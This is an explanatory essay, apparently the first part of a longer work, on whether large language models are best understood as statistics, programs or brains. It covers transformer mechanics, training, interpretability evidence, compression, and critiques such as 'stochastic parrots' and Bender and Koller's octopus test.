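# Analogies for large language models: statistics, computer programs and the human brain

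## What is a large language model, and what should an analogy for it explain?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Engineers choose the network's structure and training procedure, but nobody writes down how it should translate a sentence or add two numbers. Training determines how it does these things by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, and researchers have so far worked out only a small part of what those parameters do together.

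People tend to explain large language models by comparing them with something familiar, usually statistics (often in the form of a phone's autocomplete), a computer program or the human brain. These comparisons are hard to judge without knowing which part of the system each one is about, so this section describes the parts first.

### How a model continues "The cat sat"

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of an open model with 16 billion weights, which are the numbers set during training.

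Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The cat sat" probably becomes three tokens, but rarer words are split into pieces. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's software splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Instella-MoE has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens and stores a vector for each one, which in this model is a list of 2,048 numbers. The model looks up the vector for each token in "The cat sat", and at this stage the vector for "sat" is the same whatever words come before it.

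The vectors then pass through 27 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Neither part replaces the vectors; each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write a standard layer like this, with $h$ for the vectors at all positions and some scaling steps left out:

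$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The running total is the "residual stream". Whatever an early layer adds to it stays in the sum, where any later layer can read it. (Instella-MoE departs a little from the formula to save time: some of its parts start work on a total that still lacks the newest update.)

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer of Instella-MoE has 16 attention heads. At the position of "sat", each head assigns weights to "The", "cat" and "sat" itself, then uses them to compute a weighted average of information from those positions. One head might add the information that the sitter is an animal to the vector for "sat". Heads use only the current and earlier positions, so the vector for "cat" never receives anything from "sat".

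The MLP part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again to get back to the original length. Without the nonlinear function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one. In the small 16-layer model of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the vector grows from 2,048 numbers to 8,192 and shrinks back. Many current models have alternative MLPs, or "experts", within a layer and use only some of them for each token. In 26 of Instella-MoE's 27 layers, a router picks 6 of 64 experts for each token, alongside two that always run. The model uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights to process any one token.

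After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, "sat", and turns it into 128,896 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there were only three candidates, "on", "down" and "quietly", with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ordinary software outside the network then samples one token from these probabilities. If it draws "on", the software appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "The cat sat on". This loop repeats, with the model's weights unchanged, until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

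### How training sets the weights

The weights start out random, so the predictions are in effect random too. In pretraining, the training software feeds the model a very large body of text and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token were "on", the toy model above would incur a penalty of about 0.4; if it were "quietly", about 2.4. The software then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, and moves it slightly that way. This procedure accepts any arrangement of weights that lowers the penalty and does not specify how the model should arrive at the right prediction.

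Instella-MoE was trained this way on 7.1 trillion tokens. For most of that training, it also had to predict the token after the next one, with smaller penalties for mistakes, so "next-token prediction" slightly simplifies even pretraining.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on selected text. Post-training begins by teaching the model to imitate example answers, which is still next-token prediction but on a much narrower range of text. Next, the model is trained on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the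 result. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) splits this stage into two jobs: the model writes attempts, and a training program computes from their scores how to change the weights. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights according to how well its answers score, rather than how well it predicts text that a person wrote. An answer scores well if it is correct, whether or not anyone would have been likely to write it. The model still works by giving probabilities to tokens, one position after another.

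### How researchers look inside

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes on "The cat sat", but the numbers are hard to interpret, even one neuron at a time. A single neuron, such as one of the 8,192 numbers in the widened vector of the small model's MLP, often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside trained networks. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something identifiable, such as "Texas". Barez and colleagues hold that a feature's activity should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change what the model does with the concept. To find candidate features, a researcher can train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict a chosen property from the recorded activity. She can also train a second network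 to break the activity up into many patterns, only a few of them active at any moment, and label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a set of components or features and the connections that carry information between them. Some researchers look for the attention heads and MLP layers that are enough to reproduce a skill, such as comparing two numbers, across a set of test questions. Others trace how features led to the output on one prompt.

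In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have stored the ending of a very similar sentence from its training. Using an approximate copy of the model, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which, and found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed those features in the real model and switched on "California" features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

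That last step is an intervention, which makes it stronger evidence than the diagram. If the rest of the network had not used the "Texas" activity, swapping it for "California" would have left the answer at Austin. The experiment does not rule out memorisation altogether, and Lindsey and colleagues think that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two steps. They also report that their graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

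Even a perfect correlation cannot settle the matter, because a probe is a separate classifier trained by the researcher and may pick up information that the model computes but never uses. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model saw a few worked examples of a task in its prompt and a probe recognised the task from the model's activity with 100% accuracy. Transplanting that activity at a single position into another prompt transferred the task 0% of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from the last layer's vectors for the objects, but changing those vectors did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count, but changing the vectors flipped the answer.

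One remedy is to delete the property from the model's activity and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Elazar and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts it. As a control, the experimenter deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any damage might make the model perform slightly worse.

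A failed intervention, though, is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In the experiment with the 0% result, the task did carry over once the experimenters transplanted activity at nearly all the relevant positions. The model was using the information but had copies of it in many places. Even a successful intervention identifies one cause without ruling out others. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers can find a direction in a model's activity that makes the model refuse more or less often, but it may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

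### Four things a comparison can be about

Somebody who says that a language model "is like" something else may have any of four things in mind:

- the training goal, meaning what the penalties and rewards push the weights towards;
- the code that runs the model, which does the multiplications, the softmax and the loop;
- the computation that the trained weights perform, such as getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin;
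- the behaviour that a user sees.

The code for a language model can be short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small one in 200 lines of plain Python, and he remarks that "everything else is just efficiency". In *chat gpt 2 in c*, Nicholas Carlini runs OpenAI's early model GPT-2 with a C program of roughly 3,100 bytes, of which the transformer takes 600. But the program has to load GPT-2's weights from a file, and even the smallest version has more than a hundred million of them. If the file contained random numbers instead, the program would still run, but it would print gibberish.

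The comparison "a language model is a program that somebody wrote" is true of the code, which Carlini wrote and a patient reader could go through line by line, but false of the computation that the weights perform. No line in those 3,100 bytes concerns Texas, English or rhyme. Reading the C code does not show whether the weights amount to some other kind of program, one that no person wrote.

Cognitive scientists have long separated levels in a similar way. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models, with the training goal at the top and the weights and neurons at the bottom. Marr's scheme has no separate level for hand-written code, which matters a good deal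 when someone compares a model to a program.

A model's training goal is distinct from its behaviour but can still affect it. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training goal alone that models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where how common it is should not matter. In one test, reported by Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked how many letters a list contained. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how well current models count, but they do show an effect that we would miss if we treated training goal and behaviour as strictly separate.

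A description that fits a system at one level does not rule out other descriptions at other levels. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls the mistake of assuming that it does the "Redescription Fallacy". For example, a critic points out that a model only does linear algebra, or only predicts tokens, and concludes that it cannot reason. By the same argument, a piano could not produce harmony because it only has hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it only has neurons firing. The critic may be right that the model cannot reason, but showing this takes evidence, beyond the redescription itself, that this kind of linear algebra cannot carry out reasoning.

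### What public debate mixes up

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) traces six popular beliefs to confusions of this sort, though he grants that each contains some truth.

| Belief | What is right in it | What it runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Pretraining consists of next-token prediction | The training goal and the finished product |
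| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits a distribution over possible continuations | The distribution and one sample from it |
| Models only memorise their training text | They do reproduce some passages word for word | Memory in the weights, in the prompt and in outside storage |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed in use, but a product may store data elsewhere | The same three kinds of memory |
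| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Removable filters do exist in some products | Changes to the weights and filters outside them |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at tasks and being an agent |

Lin points out that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broader critique that also covered the scale of models and where their training text came from. The phrase became a theory of how models work only when people repeated it without the rest of the critique.

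We can check the belief about averages with the cat example, in which the toy model gave "on" a probability of 0.67. Most chat products have a setting called the "temperature", and they divide all the scores by it before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "on" rises to 0.87, so the output becomes more predictable even though no weight has changed. Bland writing may therefore come from a company's settings or post-training, and does not necessarily follow from the mathematics of prediction.

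A product can also differ in accuracy from the model inside it. Lin cites a test on which GPT-4's factual accuracy improved by 32.6 to 49.0% when software fetched relevant documents and added them to the prompt, although the model's weights were unchanged. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes the point from the user's perspective, noting that people turn to these systems for jokes and advice and would not be content with just any next token.

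The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is a useful example of fine-tuning because its weights are public. Its official app uses server-side filters to interrupt answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running the weights without the app removes those filters, but some censorship remains because post-training put it into the same weights the model uses for mathematics and coding. Outside groups have reduced the refusals by training the model further or editing its weights, and they report that this largely preserves its reasoning ability.

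Lin's scheme is strongest on the gap between a training goal and a product, and weaker on what happens in between. He accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of a model "at the mechanistic level". This is an odd use of "mechanistic", because next-token prediction describes the network's input and output, and interpretability researchers reserve "mechanism" for the steps that connect them. Two models could predict the same token by quite different steps.

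### The three comparisons

The comparison to statistics fits both the training goal and the output of a large language model. The model learns from a large amount of text what tends to come next, and it outputs probabilities for the possible continuations. The dismissive version of the comparison says that the model is a phone's autocomplete on a larger scale, and that everything it writes reflects how often words occurred together in its training text.

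People who call a model a program are usually thinking of the machine it runs on. The model takes an input, goes through fixed steps on an ordinary computer and returns an output. One might then expect its results to be exact and repeatable, and an engineer to be able to find the line of code responsible for a mistake.

The brain comparison began with the structure of the network, which has many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change through learning. It has also gained support from experiments in which a language model's internal activity helps predict brain recordings from people hearing or reading the same words.

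One view, based on research into circuits, is that all three analogies are imperfect. On this view, "just statistics" fails because models have induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern in the prompt even if the pattern never occurred in training. The program analogy is misleading because people write a program's instructions explicitly, whereas a model learns its behaviour, does not separate code from data, and can do tasks such as summarising that are very hard to write as code. The brain is probably the closest analogy, because brains and models are both good at learning and at recognising patterns, but the transformer's design does not follow the brain's. The proposed alternative is "emergent circuits", specialised sub-networks of attention heads and MLP neurons that come to work together during training and carry out the model's tasks.

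## In what sense is a language model statistics?

Before asking what "just statistics" leaves out, it helps to see how much of it is literally true.

### Counting which word comes next

The simplest language model is a table of counts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked with such models in 1948 and showed that anyone can imitate English using only a book. They pick a word, open the book at another page, read until they find that word, write down the word after it, and repeat the process with the new word.

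This procedure samples from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. An n-gram model uses runs of N words, so it looks at the last N − 1. Suppose the entire training text is "the cat sat on the mat. the cat ran." The word "the" occurs three times, twice before "cat" and once before "mat", so

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{the cat})}{\text{count}(\text{the})} = \frac{2}{3}$$

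After "cat", the words "sat" and "ran" have a probability of 1/2 each. The model can write "the cat ran", but also "the cat sat on the cat ran", because when it chooses the word after the second "the", it no longer takes "on" into account. A trigram model would avoid this mistake, since "on the" only ever comes before "mat", but it would have no probabilities for the next word after "under the", which never occurs in the text.

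A large language model gives its predictions in the same form. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states the standard definition, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

To get the probability of "cat ran" after "the", the bigram model multiplies the probabilities of the two words: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Predicting the next word is a broader goal than it sounds, because a model that got every next-token probability right would also have the right probability for every sentence, essay and proof.

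Averaging the pretraining penalty from the previous section over a whole text gives the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 p_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. Over the three places where "the" occurs in the cat text, a model that gives "cat" 2/3 and "mat" 1/3 has an average penalty of 0.92 bits. The penalty rises to 1 bit if the model gives them 1/2 each, and to 1.21 bits if it gives "cat" 0.9 and "mat" 0.1. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. For a bigram model, these are exactly the frequencies in the table of counts.

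### A Markov chain with too many states to count

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current state. The bigram model is a Markov chain whose state is the latest word. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that any language model with a fixed maximum context is also a Markov chain, regardless of its internal workings. The proof treats everything in the context window as a single state. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one.

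If such a model ran for long enough, its text would therefore settle into one long-run distribution, whatever the prompt. Zekri and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny model that has two tokens and a context of three, which gives it 14 possible states. At a temperature of 1 it settled after about 300 steps, and at a temperature of 2 after about 30. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps. They suggest using the long-run distribution as a proxy for a model's understanding of language. This seems a poor proxy, because the distribution doesn't depend on the prompt, and people use these models for how they respond to prompts.

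The result is correct, but it says very little about any particular model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 10, the number of full-length states is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

Instella-MoE, the open model from the previous section, was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Even if no run of ten tokens repeated, that text would cover fewer than one in 10³⁴ of these states. For the full context of GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues compare 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens with about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. Almost every context given to a model is therefore new, as "under the" was for the trigram model, and a table of counts would have no entry for it. A language model still has to produce sensible probabilities in these cases, and the Markov description doesn't explain how it does so.

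The word "Markov" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post that separates seven versions of the "stochastic parrot" critique, says that language models are not Markovian. By a Markov chain it means a stored set of transition frequencies, whereas Zekri and colleagues use the mathematical definition, under which any computation can produce the transition probabilities. Each claim is correct under its own definition. It is a mistake, though, to show that a model is a Markov chain in the mathematical sense and then talk as if it contained a table. *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) describes such a table, a "statistical word ledger" that the model updates after every guess. It calls this story "simplistic", and the story cannot be literally true, because 16 billion weights cannot store 10⁴⁷ entries.

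Being a Markov chain has a few consequences. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes one in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (begun in 2023, last updated in April 2026). His example is a random source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. To predict it perfectly, a machine needs to remember only one bit, which records whether the current block has had an odd or even number of 1s so far. A model with a fixed window cannot always do this, because the block may have started before the window did. A longer window makes such failures rarer but never eliminates them. Shalizi says he has no idea what this implies in practice.

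Another consequence, which is easier to observe, is that a model can get stuck in a loop when it repeatedly rephrases its own output. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds, showing the model only the latest version each time. When the software always took the most probable token, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Any deterministic process with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so a loop was inevitable, but the number of sentences in it depended on what the model had learned.

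### Attention as a weighted average

Statistics also turns up inside the transformer. Suppose you want to estimate the price of a house from the prices of houses that have already sold. You could average them all, giving more weight to the ones most like yours. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed this method in 1964, and statisticians call it kernel smoothing. For a new point $x_o$ and known pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the estimate is

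$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} \frac{K(x_i, x_o)}{\sum_{j} K(x_j, x_o)}\, y_i$$

where the kernel $K$ is a function that measures how similar two points are. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a "query" $q$. With two more learned matrices, it turns the vector at each position it can use into a "key" $k_i$ and a "value" $v_i$. Now take the formula above and put the query in place of the new point, the keys in place of the known points and the values in place of the known prices. For the kernel, choose the exponential of the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$:

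$$\text{output} = \sum_{i} \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}\, v_i$$

This is the standard attention formula. Tsai, Bai and colleagues seem to have been the first to publish the match, in *Transformer Dissection* (2019). Shalizi worked it out independently in 2023, after reading the original transformer paper several times without seeing what attention was for.

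At the position of "sat" in "The cat sat", the scores after the division might be 2 for "cat", 1 for "sat" and 0 for "The". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores of 3, 2 and 1 in the previous section gave the same figures because only the gaps between scores matter. If the first number in each value vector is 10 for "cat", 5 for "sat" and 0 for "The", the first number of the head's output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.09 × 0, or about 7.9.

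So a central operation of every transformer is a statistical method from 1964. But an attention head averages over the positions in the prompt, whereas the house-price estimate averages over the data the method learned from. The model does not find similar passages in its training text and blend what came next, as the term "kernel smoothing" may suggest. Shalizi's first sketch of a language model in the notebook works that way, and he then lists what is wrong with the sketch, including that an actual language model does not keep its training text.

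The scores also measure similarity only loosely. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, the score of "cat" from the position of "sat" need not equal the score in the other direction. A kernel in the strict sense is symmetric, and *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that standard attention does not qualify. The asymmetry may not matter much in practice, since Tsai and colleagues got similar results with symmetric kernels in translation and text prediction. It matters more that the kernel is learned in training, so nobody has to specify that a verb's subject is relevant to the verb. The formula also leaves out the MLP parts, which do not compute averages, and after the first layer the heads average vectors that earlier layers have already changed.

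Shalizi pairs the reaction "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" with "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!", and does the same for Markov models. He points out that many capable people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything close to a modern language model, which he finds humbling for people who thought they understood their own tools. If the kernel smoothing formula is decades old and the performance is new, the formula alone cannot explain the performance. Much of the explanation must lie in what the formula leaves open, such as the learned matrices and the way the layers combine.

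### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

Any model that predicts text can also compress it without loss, and better predictions make the compressed file smaller. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this equivalence between prediction and compression back to Shannon.

Arithmetic coding connects the two. Suppose a sender wants to transmit "cat ran" to a receiver, and both have the bigram model from above and know that the text begins with "the". The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities, so "cat" gets the part from 0 to 2/3 and "mat" gets the rest. Then she divides the part for "cat" in the same way, so "sat" gets 0 to 1/3 and "ran" gets 1/3 to 2/3. Any number between 1/3 and 2/3, such as 0.5, identifies "cat ran". The receiver makes the same divisions and recovers the words by checking which parts contain 0.5.

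A probable text gets a wide interval, and picking out a number in a wide interval takes fewer binary digits than in a narrow one. The number of bits needed is the negative logarithm of the width, here −log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.58, plus at most two extra bits for the whole message. This logarithm is the same sum of penalties that pretraining minimises. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues write in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that current training procedures already use a "maximum-compression objective".

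Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model from DeepMind, to compress data. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the compression program gzip. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it also reduced patches of photographs to less than half their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. Delétang and colleagues attribute this result to the model's ability to pick up the regularities of a new kind of data from the data in its context. If so, the model's "statistics" go well beyond how often English words occur together.

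The receiver also needs a copy of the model, and with the weights included, the compressed gigabyte comes to about 140 gigabytes. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to avoid sending the weights when the text is the model's own training data. The sender transmits the training code instead. She encodes each batch of text with the current model and then trains the model on that batch, while the receiver decodes the batch with an identical model and trains it in the same way. The receiver ends up with the full training text and a trained model.

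Conversely, any compressor can be used to predict. If adding "mat" to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, we can treat "mat" as having a probability of 2⁻³, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used gzip in this way to generate the right half of a photograph from the left half. They report that neither gzip nor Chinchilla produced a coherent picture, but that gzip's was much noisier. Both programs can compress and predict, but gzip works by storing recurring strings and pointing back to them, so we learn little about how something works from knowing that it is a compressor.

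Shalizi proposes a harder test, in which a compressor from the same family as gzip would get as much memory as a large language model, be trained on the same text, and be used in a chatbot. If there is enough training text, he expects it to predict about as well as the language model on average, but he is more curious about how it would do in other respects. As of his latest update, he didn't know of anyone who had tried this.

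### The blurry JPEG

The best-known version of the compression comparison is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). He begins with a Xerox photocopier that, in 2013, copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres and labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored similar-looking patches of the image only once. The copy was sharp, so the error was hard to notice.

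Chiang argues that ChatGPT is a lossy copy of the web in the same sense. It has discarded most of the detail and fills the gaps with something plausible, but its output doesn't look blurry because it is fluent prose. This analogy explains why models paraphrase instead of quoting and why their false statements look just like their true ones, which the mathematical account of compression does not explain.

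The two kinds of compression are closely related. In arithmetic coding, the model supplies the probabilities and the transmitted bits specify which possibility occurred, so the decoder can reproduce the original exactly. If the receiver feeds random bits into the decoder instead, the same weights produce a plausible but invented random sample from the model, which is what a chatbot produces.

Chiang's comparison assumes that there is an original for the model to restore. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow questions this in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). There are many ways to write a good encyclopedia article on a topic, and a model only needs to produce one of them, not necessarily the one on Wikipedia. Fortnow compares this with making orange-juice concentrate, where the water you add later is not the water that was taken out. In his formula, a program of length $|p|$ describes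 a set of $m$ possible articles, and identifying the real one takes another $\log m$ bits. With 1,024 equally good articles, that is 10 bits, which a chatbot doesn't need in order to write a good article.

A reader replied to Fortnow that the "original" in Chiang's comparison is the knowledge in the text, not its exact wording. I think whether a loss matters depends on the kind of content. A room's area has one right answer, so losing it does damage, but an explanation can be worded in many right ways. Chiang distinguishes acceptable blurriness, which is restating something in other words, from unacceptable blurriness, which is making things up.

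Chiang also assumes that what a model keeps is superficial, but his own example suggests otherwise. He observes that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, so good enough compression would amount to learning the rules. He thought that language models had not got that far, because GPT-3 was right on only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers and seemed not to carry the 1. That was a fair observation about a model from 2020, but it does not show that models cannot compress further. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* now cites contest and research mathematics among the things that models do at expert level.

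Chiang said he would give up the comparison if models started producing text good enough to train new models on. Reinforcement learning comes close to meeting this condition, because it trains a model on its own attempts. However, the scores given to those attempts add information that the attempts lack, so the improvement does not come from the model's text alone.

### Is prediction the job or the mechanism?

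Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't show that it does nothing more than autocomplete. A bigram table and a transformer can both be trained to minimize cross-entropy on the same text, yet the table is only a list of counts, while the transformer can identify Texas as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The training goal is therefore not enough to determine how a model makes its predictions.

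*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues by analogy with evolution that prediction shaped a model's internal workings but does not describe them. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his brain to keep a vow of celibacy. The essay gives the example of Claude deciding where to break a line of text. This is next-token prediction, yet researchers found that the model tracks its place in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions and compares it with the width of the line.

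I think the argument refutes the inference from "trained to predict" to "only autocomplete". It gives less support to the essay's further suggestion that, at the right level of description, models and people both do "good, normal thinking". Being selected for one thing is compatible with almost any mechanism, including a crude one, so that suggestion needs evidence from inside the model. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes a simpler objection to the word "just". If GPT-2 and GPT-5 are both "just" predicting tokens, the phrase cannot explain why GPT-2 writes fluent nonsense and GPT-5 is a competent programmer.

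### What reinforcement learning changes

The autocomplete description has a further problem, which is that predicting text is no longer the only thing that developers train models to do. Reinforcement learning replaces the probability of existing text with the average score $R$ of text $y$ that the model writes itself:

$$\text{pretraining: } \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{text}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] \qquad\quad \text{reinforcement learning: } \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\big]$$

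Suppose that two thirds of the web pages that quote a riddle give the popular wrong answer. The best possible predictor of those pages would give that answer a probability of 2/3. If software then awarded 1 point for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, answers sampled from this predictor would average 1/3 of a point. The highest-scoring model would give the right answer every time. It would predict the web pages very badly, because it would give zero probability to the answer most of them contain. Its output would still be a set of probabilities for the next token, but these would no longer estimate how often anything occurs in a body of text and would be closer to a policy for what to write.

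The score also usually comes only at the end. In *BOW* (2025), a model writes out its reasoning about which words could plausibly come next in a text, without seeing the real one, and then receives a single score for all of the reasoning. The aim is still to predict a word, so prediction and reinforcement learning can be combined. But the individual tokens in the reasoning have no correct answers to be compared with, unlike the tokens in pretraining.

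In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper shows how a model behaves without post-training. She prompted the base version of GPT-2 with "who was the president in 1880". It continued the text as if in mid-sentence, describing a president who resigned under fire and later won election to Congress. She concludes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour of current products comes from what developers do after building the predictor. Her comparison can't establish that much, because GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than current models, as she partly acknowledges. Separating the effect of post-training from the effects of size and age would require comparing the base and finished versions of the same model.

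One of her readers replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions", and that nearly all of the information was already in the base model. The last claim is plausible, and base training for the largest Olmo 3 model took about five times as long as post-training. But the reply rules out very little, which is the main reason it is hard to refute. Everything a language model does is a distribution over tokens, so any change in its behaviour, however large, would count as a shift in the distribution.

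A better reply comes from experiments. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could count to 30 but not to 29. It also starts from evolution, but it compares such lapses to traits that evolution left in people, such as back pain and a love of fatty food. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. The tasks included decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed amount and reversing a list of words. Like the five other models tested, o1 was more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

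So training for reasoning did not erase the effects of pretraining, at least in a model from 2024. This is consistent with the Astral Codex Ten essay, since a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction can do arithmetic and still have a weakness for sugar. It is also consistent with a model that works through the cipher but leans towards familiar text when the result is uncertain. The unlikely answers that a model gets right are the evidence against "only autocomplete", because a system that merely guessed familiar text would get almost none of them.

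## Can counts of its training text account for what a model writes?

A model that gets unlikely answers right might still only be rearranging pieces of its training text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this view. It describes a "stochastic parrot" as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", based on how likely those sequences are to combine and without reference to meaning.

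The definition combines two claims. The first is that a model's text has no meaning behind it: no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's mind. The second is that the model produces text by recombining pieces of its training text. Either claim could be true without the other. A child can recite a memorised poem and mean every word, while a program that prints random letters will soon produce strings that nobody has ever written, with no meaning behind them. Researchers can test the claim about recombination by comparing a model's output with its training text. Whether they can test the claim about meaning depends on how they define meaning.

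### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. To understand "Open the window!", a listener has to work out what the speaker wants done to an actual window. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. They argue that no amount of such training can teach a system how expressions relate to intents, because the strings don't come with the intents.

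In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!", which A may well accept. When a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus fails because it cannot connect the words to sticks or bears. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same plea for help, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

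One objection is that with enough text the octopus could learn to give good answers. Bender and Koller reply that people keep having new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Their argument leaves out the possibility that the octopus learns a general procedure instead, like the calculator that could replace Chiang's file of sums.

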